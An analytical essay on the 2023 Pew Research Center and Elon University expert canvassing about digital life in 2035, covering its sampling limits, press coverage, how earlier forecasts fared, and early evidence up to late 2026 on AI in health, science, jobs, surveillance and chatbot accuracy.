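# The 2023 Pew Research Center and Elon University Report on the Best and Worst Changes in Digital Life by 2035

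## How the experts were chosen, what they were asked and how they answered

On 21 June 2023 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, and Elon University in North Carolina published a 232-page report on how AI and other digital technology might change life by 2035. Janna Anderson, director of Elon's Imagining the Internet Center, and Lee Rainie, Pew's director of internet and technology research, wrote it. The report, *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), collects written predictions from 305 people, among them computer scientists, internet engineers, business and policy leaders, academics and activists. Broadly, they hoped for better health care, science and education, and feared surveillance, disinformation, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Most of the report consists of quotations from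 their answers. The only figures on their outlook come from one multiple-choice question about their mood.

The series behind the report dates back to 2000, when Rainie visited Elon and suggested collecting early predictions about the internet. By 2003, Anderson and her students had logged more than 4,200 predictions made between 1990 and 1995. In 2004, according to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*, a suggestion from the futurist Bruce Sterling led Rainie to fund the first web survey asking experts about the internet's future. Pew and Elon call each round a "canvassing". It is not a poll, because they invite many chosen people to give their views instead of drawing a random sample. The June 2023 report is based on the 16th round, and Elon University's *Surveys XVI and XVII 2023-24* lists a 17th, on the impact of AI by 2040, published in February 2024.

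### Invitations and respondents

Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (2023), the online version of the report's methods chapter, describes the procedure. Pew and Elon emailed more than 10,000 "experts and members of the interested public." The mailing list consisted mainly of people they had identified in earlier rounds and people whose predictions from the early 1990s were in the database. They also wrote to officials, technology companies, think tanks, university faculty and graduate students, nonprofits, and people active in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Recipients could fill in a web form between 27 December 2022 and 21 February 2023, and Pew and Elon encouraged them to share the link. A total of 305 people answered at least one question.

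That puts the response rate at about 3% at most. Dividing 305 by 10,000 gives 3.05%, but the true rate is lower because more than 10,000 invitations went out, and it may be lower still because some of the 305 may have come through a forwarded link without being invited. Pew published neither the exact number of emails nor the number of people who arrived by a forwarded link, so nobody outside the project can calculate a more precise rate. The turnout was low even for the series. For the canvassing of summer 2021, described in Pew Research Center's *Visions of the Internet in 2035*, the organizers also emailed more than 10,000 people, and Elon University's *Survey XIII 2021-2022* puts the number of experts who responded at 860. Sending out two essay questions between Christmas and New Year may have contributed to the drop, though the methods chapter offers no explanation.

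Of the 305 experts, 284 answered at least one question about their background. (The PDF has a garbled sentence here about a "yes-no initial question" that this canvassing did not contain. The online version makes sense.) Among those who gave a location, 72% were in North America. Asked for their primary area of interest, 37% chose professor or teacher, 18% futurist or consultant, 15.5% research scientist and 6.5% technology developer or administrator. The rest were advocates, business leaders, internet pioneers or "other". Pew gives no figure for how many worked on AI, which matters for a report with AI in its title. The list of experts started from two decades of internet surveys, so it probably leans toward people who know the internet and its politics better than they know machine learning, although some well-known AI researchers do appear.

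### The questions and the mood results

Respondents were asked two open-ended questions, one about the "best and most beneficial" changes likely to occur by 2035 in digital technology and people's use of it, and the other about the "most harmful or menacing" ones. Both questions covered the same five areas of life: human-centered development of digital tools; human rights; human knowledge; health and well-being; and connections, governance and institutions. Respondents were then asked how, on balance, the developments they foresaw made them feel, and were given five answers to choose from. The two right-hand columns of the table total these results in two ways.

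| Answer | Share | At least as concerned as excited | At least as excited as concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally excited and concerned | 42% | 42 | 42 |
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 37 | |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | | 18 |
| Neither excited nor concerned | 2% | | |
| Not much real change expected | 2% | | |
| Total | 101% (rounding) | 79 | 60 |

Anderson and Rainie's overview introduces the fears with the 79% of experts who were at least as concerned as excited. For the hopes, it gives separate figures for the 18% who were more excited than concerned and the 42% who were equally excited and concerned. Together, these make 60% who were at least as excited as concerned. Both totals are correct, and both include the same 42%. In Elon University's press announcement, *As AI spreads* (2023), Anderson described the 79% as people who "have some concerns," but the form did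 not offer that option. Experts who chose "more excited than concerned" may also have some concerns, so the share with some concern is probably above 79%. For the same reason, the share with some excitement is probably above 60%.

Whichever way the answers are added, about twice as many respondents leaned toward concern (37%) as toward excitement (18%). The question order may have pushed some of them toward worry, since the question about their mood came right after the one asking for the most menacing changes. Reversing the order for half of the respondents would have shown whether it did, but Pew describes no such check.

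### Limits built into the method

The respondents are an opt-in sample, made up of whoever chose to answer. If all 305 answered the mood question, the 79% stands for about 240 people. For a random sample of 305, the margin of error would be roughly 4.6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes people are selected by chance, and these respondents selected themselves. Strong views, free time or a cause to promote can move a person to write two short essays for no pay, and may well go along with being more worried or more hopeful than one's colleagues. The 79% could therefore be too high or too low. Pollsters correct for this kind of error by weighting, but no one can do that here because there is no agreed population of technology experts to weight toward.

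The prompts also shaped the content. Everyone was asked for both the best and the worst changes in five named areas, so the report was almost certain to contain hopes and fears in all five, and their presence is not a finding. It might have been informative to see who answered only one of the two requests. Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023), a web page with most of the unsigned answers, has some fifty entries, of which eight deal only with harms and one only with benefits. This may mean that people found fears easier to write about, but the numbers are tiny, and one of the eight repeats part of a longer answer elsewhere on the page.

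The survey did not require respondents to give probabilities. The prompts asked for changes that were "likely to occur," but many respondents wrote about what they hoped for, or about what could happen if nobody acted. Two people can describe an outcome in the same words even if one thinks it 90% likely and the other 10%. Editing can make it even harder to tell how likely a respondent thought an outcome was. In the report, an anonymous computer scientist introduces a list of harms as outcomes that are "possible if trendlines continue." In the version on Elon University's page, the same list begins "I expect the following potential harmful outcomes by 2035." Pew describes its editing as light and for style and readability, but these two wordings differ in how likely they make the harms sound.

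The forecasts also have no resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what would make a forecast right or wrong. Robin Raskin, an author and event organizer, made one of the more concrete predictions, wagering that half of American higher education will have to shut. It is unclear whether this means half of the colleges, the students or the spending, and whether a merger would count. Two honest judges could therefore look at the same statistics in 2035 and disagree about whether Raskin had won.

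The summaries of the themes have a similar gap, because they give no counts. Anderson and Rainie write that "some" respondents feared one thing, that "a share" said another, and that job loss was a "topmost concern." Supporting these claims would require assigning every answer to themes and publishing the tally. Anderson and Rainie published no tally, so "some" could mean six people or a hundred. The introduction to Elon University's own edition of the report, *Predicting the Best and Worst of Digital Life By 2035* (2023), refers to the "most-prevalent themes" but gives no counts to support that phrase.

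An answer featured prominently in the report was not necessarily a common one, because the editors decided which answers to feature. They opened with answers they found "incisive," gave a long chapter to essays by what they call leading participants, and sorted a further selection by theme. Four of the essays, by Yoshua Bengio, a co-winner of the Turing Award for work on deep learning, and by Douwe Kiela, Alon Halevy and Reza Zadeh, were not answers to the form. They are reprints from The Batch, an AI newsletter whose editors had asked leaders in the field for their hopes for 2023, rather than for 2035. Anderson and Rainie acknowledge the reprinting in a line above the essays, but the methods chapter lists all four writers among the key respondents. Readers can partly get around the editors' selection, since Elon posted the signed answers and most of the unsigned ones on separate pages, in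 random order and without analysis.

Many respondents chose to stay anonymous. Anonymity lets an employee of a technology company criticize the industry more freely, but readers cannot judge how much such a person knows or look up what they predicted before. Some unsigned answers come with a description, such as a director of applied science at a large technology company, while others have only "an anonymous respondent." Bart Knijnenburg, a privacy researcher at Clemson University, raised a more basic doubt in Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023), asking how anyone could know that "real humans, rather than bots" were answering the survey.

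### When the answers came in

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four weeks before the form opened. The chatbot brought generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video, to a mass public, and many respondents mention it. GPT-4, a much stronger model, came out on 14 March 2023, three weeks after the form closed, so respondents were judging the future from the first version of ChatGPT. Charles Fadel, who writes about AI in education, cited GPT-3 as the kind of model that was "surprising everyone." Knijnenburg, however, refers twice to "GPT4" and to mistakes it had already made. This was probably a slip for the model then behind ChatGPT, though the answers may instead have been revised after the form closed.

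The timing also matters for a comparison in the report's overview, where Anderson and Rainie write that some of their respondents had expressed fears that "align with" a statement issued on 30 May 2023. In that one-sentence statement, a group of AI researchers and technology leaders said that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The respondents had finished writing more than three months before it was issued, so they cannot have been echoing it. This makes the agreement somewhat more interesting, but without a count it is hard to say how much there was.

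### The disclaimer and the press

Anderson and Rainie were open about the sampling. They call the project a nonscientific canvassing based on a nonrandom sample on the report's second page, and they warn more strongly in the methods chapter that the results are "not projectable to any population" beyond the respondents. Elon's press announcement also includes the word "nonscientific" in its second paragraph. Reading the 79% as the view of technology experts in general goes against this explicit warning. However, the disclaimer covers only who answered, not the missing counts and probabilities, and a title beginning "Experts Predict" would have reached many more people than a note on method.

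In the Fortune article *Huge A.I. study issues predictions about life in 2035*, Pastis (2023) wrote that Pew had canvassed more than 300 experts for an "elaborate" report, but left out that the sample was nonrandom and self-selected. He correctly split the 79% into its 42% and 37%. He also quoted an email from Anderson, who wrote that in 20 years of collecting experts' thoughts "their fears have never before been so profound." Anderson had read the earlier answers, so this is an informed impression. It is not a measured trend, because the questions and the people who chose to answer changed from round to round.

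The article makes a plainer error with its darkest quotation. Pastis has Jim Fenton, a veteran of the Internet Engineering Task Force, predicting that human rights will become an "oxymoron" under a global dictatorship. That prediction comes from the next entry in the report, by an unnamed research director of a global futures project. Fenton's own answer was much milder. He wrote that surveillance was increasing, that governments had little incentive to legislate for privacy, and that being watched would affect people's behavior and mental state. In the fuller text on Elon University's page, the research director also expected less waste, healthier homes and digital platforms that would strengthen democracy, which the Fortune article left out.

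Pastis also put Halevy, then a director at Meta's Reality Labs, first among the experts whose predictions "sketch a look into the future," although Halevy's essay was one of the newsletter reprints. The omitted caveat would have taken little space. WRAL TechWire (2023), a regional technology outlet in North Carolina, put "nonscientific, from a nonrandom sample" in the same sentence as the number of respondents.

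## How earlier forecasts from the series turned out, and what other surveys found

Nobody can check the 2023 predictions until 2035, but some earlier forecasts from the series were about 2020. In December 2020 Janna Anderson, Lee Rainie and Emily Vogels, a research associate at Pew, reviewed eight of them, which experts had made between 2005 and 2011. In those early rounds the organizers wrote short scenarios, and respondents either agreed or disagreed with one or chose between two, then explained their answer. The table summarizes the scenarios, votes and findings from the review, Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020). The review's summary misdates two of the votes, so the dates here come from its detailed sections.

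| Scenario for 2020 | Year of vote | Vote | What the review found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has made people smarter and better at choosing | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | No clear verdict; research supports parts of both sides |
| The internet has made people much more tolerant | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | The doubters look right, given online polarization and hate groups |
| Technology firms in democracies must follow norms that protect citizens from their governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Neither this scenario nor its opposite came true |
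| English is so indispensable online that it displaces some languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | The doubters were "somewhat accurate, but with large caveats" |
| Virtual reality makes most people in technological communities more productive, and addicts many | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Not yet true |
| Most well-equipped users spend part of each day in augmented or virtual worlds | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Not yet true |
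| Knowledge workers have willingly dropped the line between work and personal time, and are better off | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true," apart from a few specifics |
| Mobile service is available to anyone anywhere at extremely low cost | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | 93% of people had 3G coverage or better, but only 53.6% used the internet, and prices varied widely |
| Online cooperation has made institutions much more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |

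(The table has nine rows because the review treats the two scenarios on virtual and augmented reality as one topic.)

In the announcement, Elon University's *New Imagining the Internet report* (2020), Rainie said most of the experts' predictions for 2020 had been "striking in their accuracy," but the table doesn't support this. The majority was right about tolerance and work, and partly right about English. It was wrong about technology firms and wrong, or at least early, about both virtual reality scenarios. Its other three predictions fell somewhere between right and wrong. Rainie may have had the written answers in mind, some of which hold up well. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, wrote in 2007–08 that the internet was feeding the extremes and shrinking the middle, and David Clark of MIT expected local languages to flourish online.

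It is hard to give the verdict much weight because Anderson and Rainie ran the canvassings, chose which forecasts to revisit and then judged them. The four rounds contained 33 scenarios about 2020 (seven, eight, ten and eight). The review covers nine, doesn't explain how they were chosen and uses no scoring rule, which left Anderson and Rainie a lot of room for interpretation. For example, they called the scenario about work indisputably true because COVID-19 had sent so many people home to work, although the scenario had workers giving up the boundary "willingly" and gaining from it. They also praised Louis Nauges, an internet strategist, for anticipating the implications of mobile connectivity, although his prediction that most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second, "anywhere, anytime," by 2020 was far from true.

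The 81% in the first row also differs from the figure that the original report led with. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Future of the Internet*, wrote that 76% of "these experts" thought the internet would enhance intelligence. That was the share among all 895 respondents. The 81% is the share among 371 longtime experts who had regularly taken part in the surveys, and the 2020 review used it without mentioning the larger group. The share among the other 524 respondents works out to about 72%.

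Some of these votes weren't forecasts, which is a bigger problem for anyone scoring them. Anderson and Rainie reported that many people who voted for a future with few restrictions on online information described their choice as a "hope" and not necessarily what they expected. Respondents were also warned on the form that they would probably struggle with most of the choices, which were meant to draw out written explanations.

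The interviews in the 2020 review are more useful than its verdicts because several respondents explained what they had missed. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued in 2009 that the internet would sharpen people's thinking, said that forecasters had treated it as a technology for handling information and overlooked its effect on emotion. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council had expected the replacement of industrial-age institutions to be well under way by 2020 and was surprised by how slowly it was happening.

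### The 2014 question about jobs

Of the series' reports from before ChatGPT, Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) comes closest to a forecast about AI that should be checkable by now. Pew and Elon asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 people who answered between November 2013 and January 2014, 48% thought so and 52% did not. Vint Cerf of Google, who was among the 52%, argued that technology had historically created more jobs than it destroyed, and that someone would have to make and service the new machines. Tom Standage of The Economist worried that workers would have less time to retrain than in earlier technological revolutions, which had been much slower.

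US employment data are consistent with the forecast made by the 52%, but they don't show that it was right. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in January 2014, and unemployment had fallen from above 6% to between 4% and 5%. These figures count all jobs, whereas the question was about jobs that AI and robots had displaced or created. Total employment also reflects population growth, the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, and the pandemic and the spending that followed it. If software had eliminated two million jobs while hospitals hired three million people to care for an aging population, the total would still have gone up. Isolating the effect of AI would require estimating how many jobs there would have been without it. Marjory Blumenthal, a technology policy analyst, made a similar point in an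 answer to the canvassing, noting that shocks such as the oil price rises of the 1970s can dwarf the effects of technology.

The wording also omits a country and a starting date, and it doesn't define "displaced," so it is unclear whether a job counts if the worker moves to a different one at the same firm. Pew's summary changed the claim by describing the 48% as expecting machines to displace "significant numbers" of workers, which could happen even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed. Many of the 52% also expected large displacement and differed mainly in thinking that new jobs would make up for it, so the two groups were probably closer than the vote suggests.

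John Markoff, then a science writer at The New York Times, objected to the format of the question. He wrote that it "didn't allow the answer that I feel strongly is accurate," which was that the matter was "too hard to predict." He did expect a vast displacement of labor, but pointed out that 15 years earlier nobody would have listed search engine optimization as a significant job category. Some of the people counted on either side may also have found the question too hard to predict and picked an answer anyway.

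Critics at the time were also unimpressed. Robohub's *Finally somebody debunks the Pew Research Center's...* (2014) quotes Erik Sofge of Popular Science, who called the whole discussion of a robot economy "nothing more than a wild guess." Sofge mocked a prediction by Stowe Boyd, a technology researcher, that robotic sex partners would be commonplace by 2025. Walter Frick of Harvard Business Review took the experts' disagreement more seriously. In the excerpt that Siegel (2014) posted as *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*, he argued that it should not comfort people who fear for their jobs. Frick gave the number of respondents as 2,551, which is the number of people who answered at least one question in that round.

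Some of the written answers are easier to check than the vote. Cerf correctly expected Google search to become a dialog by 2025. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, was wrong to expect that AI and robotics would remain a niche that did not affect most people. The robotic partners Boyd predicted had not become commonplace.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Respondents to the 2023 canvassing leaned toward concern by about two to one. Pew has since asked people who work on AI a similar question, and they leaned the other way by about three to one. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared 1,013 AI experts living in the United States with 5,410 US adults in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows their results alongside those of the 2023 canvassing and three other polls of the public from Pew Research Center (2026).

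| Group | When they answered | More excited | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | December 2022 | 15% | 38% |
| 2023 canvassing (305 people) | December 2022–February 2023 | 18% | 37% |
| US adults | July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% |
| US adults (5,410) | August 2024 | 11% | 51% |
| AI experts (1,013) | August–October 2024 | 47% | 15% |
| US adults (3,488) | June 2026 | 9% | 52% |

The first two rows are nearly identical. The invited experts felt much as ordinary Americans did in a Pew poll that ended nine days before the canvassing opened. That makes it hard to read the canvassing's mood figures as a warning from people with inside knowledge of AI, though it doesn't show that the respondents were wrong to worry. The AI experts were conference speakers whose careers depend on AI, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. Of these experts, 76% expected the technology to benefit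 them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

The three groups were recruited in very different ways. For the public, Pew recruits a standing panel by mailing randomly selected home addresses, and weights the answers to match the adult population. For the experts, researchers listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and emailed all 7,933 whose addresses they had, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. About 13% completed the survey, many of them after Pew added a $25 gift card. As with the canvassing, Pew could not weight these answers. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the study, the researcher Brian Kennedy says the sample does not represent all AI experts. It is still a better guide to people who work on AI than the 2023 canvassing, because Pew used a defined list and respondents had to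 confirm that their work relates to AI.

The canvassing differs from a poll because it lacks a random sample and weighting, not because its response rate is low. The cumulative response rate for Pew's public panel is also 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out.

The gender makeup of the expert group also affected the result. Among the AI experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. Those shares, combined with the overall figure of 47%, imply that roughly three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the excited share would have been about 42%, still far above the 18% in the canvassing.

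The questions also differed. Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel," offers three answers, and rotates the order of the excited and concerned options. The 2023 question covered social media, surveillance and everything else digital, and it was about a future that respondents had just described in writing, including its menacing changes. The canvassing also included people outside North America, while Pew surveyed only US residents. The two were more than a year and a half apart, during which the public's concern rose from 38% to 52% and then leveled off. These differences must explain some of the gap between the canvassing and the AI experts, but a drop from 37% to 15% concerned seems too large to come from wording alone and is probably due mostly to the choice of experts.

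Pew's newer question about jobs improves on the one from 2014 because it includes the answer Markoff wanted, "not sure." In June 2026, 14% of US adults chose that answer, while 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Among the AI experts surveyed in 2024, 39% expected fewer jobs.

### The canvassings of 2025 and 2026

Elon now runs the series from its Imagining the Digital Future Center, which Rainie directs. In the round that closed in February 2025, the center asked how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035. According to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, 50% of respondents expected changes to "being human" to be for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 23% expected mostly worse and 16% mostly better. The center's *Graphic* (2025) gives the results for each trait, based on 301 experts. The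 center writes that "most" of them expected mostly negative change in nine traits, but the share was only 36% to 50%, which is not a majority for any of the nine.

This round allows a cleaner comparison between experts and the public, because the center put nearly the same questions to a random sample of 1,005 US adults that July. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) shows that the gap between the two groups depended on the topic. It was large for skills that AI might assist. On decision-making and problem-solving, 40% of the experts expected more positive than negative change, against 16% of the public, and on creativity the figures were 39% and 17%. The groups hardly differed on other traits, and the experts were slightly gloomier about people's confidence in their own abilities (48% expected mostly negative change, against 43% of the public).

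In the latest round, from December 2025 to February 2026, 386 experts answered at least one question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and another 13% within 10 to 20 years. Asked how most people would feel about that, 31% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, and 32% expected the reverse.

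These rounds can't show whether experts have become less pessimistic, because the questions and the invitation list changed. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 19 points in 2023, seven in 2025 and one in 2026, but the 2023 figures are about the respondents' own feelings, the 2025 figures about the effect on human nature, and the 2026 figures about other people's satisfaction. For 2026 the center invited just over 4,000 people, 2,000 of them newly added, including AI executives and researchers. Measuring a trend would require asking a comparable group the same question each time, as Pew does in its polls of the public.

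### Forecasts that can be scored

The 82% figure has the same weakness as the 2014 vote, because nobody has defined what a "significantly larger role" would look like. The share of people who vote for an outcome is also not the probability that it will happen.

Forecasting researchers deal with both problems by asking each person for a probability and deciding in advance how the outcome will be judged. They can then compute a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90% probability to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives it 10% scores 0.81. Markoff could have answered 50%, which would have scored 0.25 whatever the outcome.

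The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, takes this approach in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly asking a group of experts for probabilities about AI. Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or later, so a tournament the institute held in 2022 gives a better idea of the results. Participants forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Subject experts put the chance by 2025 at about 9%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, put it at about 2%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. That gives Brier scores of about 0.83 for the experts and 0.96 for the superforecasters, both very poor. One question is weak evidence of anyone's skill, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but a few dozen scored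 this way would allow the kind of verdict that Rainie gave in 2020.

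## Early evidence on the predictions, up to December 2026

By December 2026, a little under a third of the time between the 2023 canvassing and the end of 2035 had passed, and researchers had started to measure some of the changes the experts hoped for or feared. Their studies nearly always measure something short of the predicted outcome, such as a test score when the prediction was about patients' health, so how far the measure is from that outcome matters at least as much as the result.

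### Health

The overview of the 2023 report describes a future in which "wonder drugs are conceived and enabled in digital spaces." The closest thing to one so far may be rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and is often fatal within a few years of diagnosis. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing it, AI identified the protein that the drug blocks and helped design the molecule. Insilico gave the first patient in its Phase 3 trial a dose on 9 September 2026. In Phase 3, a company tests a drug on enough people, for long enough, to convince regulators that it works.

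The hopes for this trial are based on a much smaller one. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* summarizes that earlier trial, in which 71 patients at 22 sites in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The difference of about 119 mL is large for a disease in which untreated patients typically lose around 200 mL a year. But Insilico split the patients among four groups, so each average comes from about 18 people, and several patients had liver injuries.

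Other drugs for this disease have looked good at the same stage and then failed. Pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 2 trial of 103 patients, but in 2023 it failed to beat a placebo in Phase 3. The lead investigator of the rentosertib trial expects approval to take three or four years if things go well, which would put one such drug on the market around 2030, while the forecast was for many. AI has sped up only the early part of the process, since patients still have to take a drug for months while doctors monitor them.

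AI has come much further in tests of diagnosis. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the study's benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated patient encounters. In each encounter, a doctor or AI system chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

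MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of those cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The rise from 22% to 36% suggests that the doctors' working conditions matter a lot. In a hospital they could also have consulted a specialist, but Microsoft compared its system with generalists working alone. The emergency cases, where the gap was 33 points instead of 47, are probably the better guide to ordinary care. Because the journal's cases all ended in a diagnosis worth publishing, they can't be used to measure how often the system would raise a false alarm about someone with nothing seriously wrong.

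An earlier study in Science was closer to clinical practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model partly on patients whom an emergency department had already treated, so its answers could not affect those patients' care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will use MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently.

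Even that study will compare diagnoses, and none of these results shows whether patients live longer. A better diagnosis lengthens a life only if a treatment exists and the patient gets it. Laurie Putnam, an educator who answered the 2023 canvassing, expected remote diagnosis to be especially valuable for older and rural patients. Testing her forecast would require giving such a system to those patients and following their health for years.

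### Knowledge

AI has added to human knowledge most clearly in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of them solve the problem fully and another 27% solve special cases. About 42% come with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6%. The company has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

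On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

The respondents in 2023 mostly hoped for science that would improve people's lives, which these proofs have not yet done. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. He had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians absorbed the new ideas, but that could take a long time.

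Most other scientists can't check their results with a program. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), and they spent most of it on more research. However, 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

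Checking AI output takes up part of the time saved by using it. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying the output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. The work this takes depends on the field. Formal rules are enough to check a proof, but confirming what a protein does requires making it in a laboratory and testing it in a living system.

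The seven-hour figure is uncertain because it rests on the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Fifteen of the study's 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind, which gives them an interest in the result. The backlog is also hard to interpret because, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, the researchers did not assess the quality of the hypotheses. If most of them are bad, testing them would mostly waste laboratory time instead of producing discoveries. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which could mean more papers without many more breakthroughs.

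The experts' hopes for public knowledge were more modest. They wanted verified facts that people could easily find. Chatbots still get facts such as voting deadlines wrong, though these seem easy. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

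Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

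The test shows that chatbots are an unreliable source for this kind of question. It did not measure how often people make the same mistakes with a search engine or a leaflet, or whether anyone missed a vote. The experts feared something broader, that lies and "targeted manipulation" would drown out basic facts.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) address that fear more directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, they had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues, then checked the models' claims. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with information, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that cared only about changing minds would therefore have a reason to accept more falsehoods.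 However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and people who ignore political messages in daily life may be harder to reach. The experiments also could not show whether the public as a whole knows less than before.

### Work and surveillance

Many respondents feared that AI would cause massive unemployment. The clearest early sign of harm is limited to young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment in occupations with different exposure to AI. In the most exposed ones, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

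The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, so it rules out the explanation that AI-exposed companies had a bad few years. It is less able to rule out causes that affect some occupations within a firm more than others. For instance, technology companies hired unusually many junior programmers during the pandemic and would probably have cut back even without AI. The 13% is also a relative figure, so it could partly reflect young people finding more work in less exposed jobs, and it can't be converted into a number of jobs that AI has destroyed.

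Studies of the whole labor market found much smaller effects. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly the mix of US occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with the pace after computers and the internet arrived, and found no discernible disruption in the first 33 months. Both results can be right, since workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labor force and companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. If that is what is happening, the effect should spread to older age groups as today's beginners fail to gain experience, and it would take several more years to show up in the totals. The evidence is compatible with the experts' fear, but the effects measured so far are much smaller than massive unemployment.

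The best regular source on surveillance is Freedom House, an American nonprofit that scores internet freedom in 72 countries on a 100-point scale. Its *Freedom on the Net 2025* found that conditions had worsened in 28 countries and improved in 17, the 15th consecutive year of global decline. This fits what the experts feared, but the score also covers other matters, such as blocked websites and prison sentences for online posts, so a country can lose points without increasing surveillance. The decline also began more than a decade before the canvassing, so respondents who expected things to get worse were extending an existing trend. The index mostly does not cover facial recognition in the streets, which several of the experts worried about.

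### Well-being

The 2023 report warned of loneliness and of people replacing real encounters with digital ones. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27% of US adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. Some confided in chatbots, asked them for advice on important life issues, or preferred them to dealing with people.

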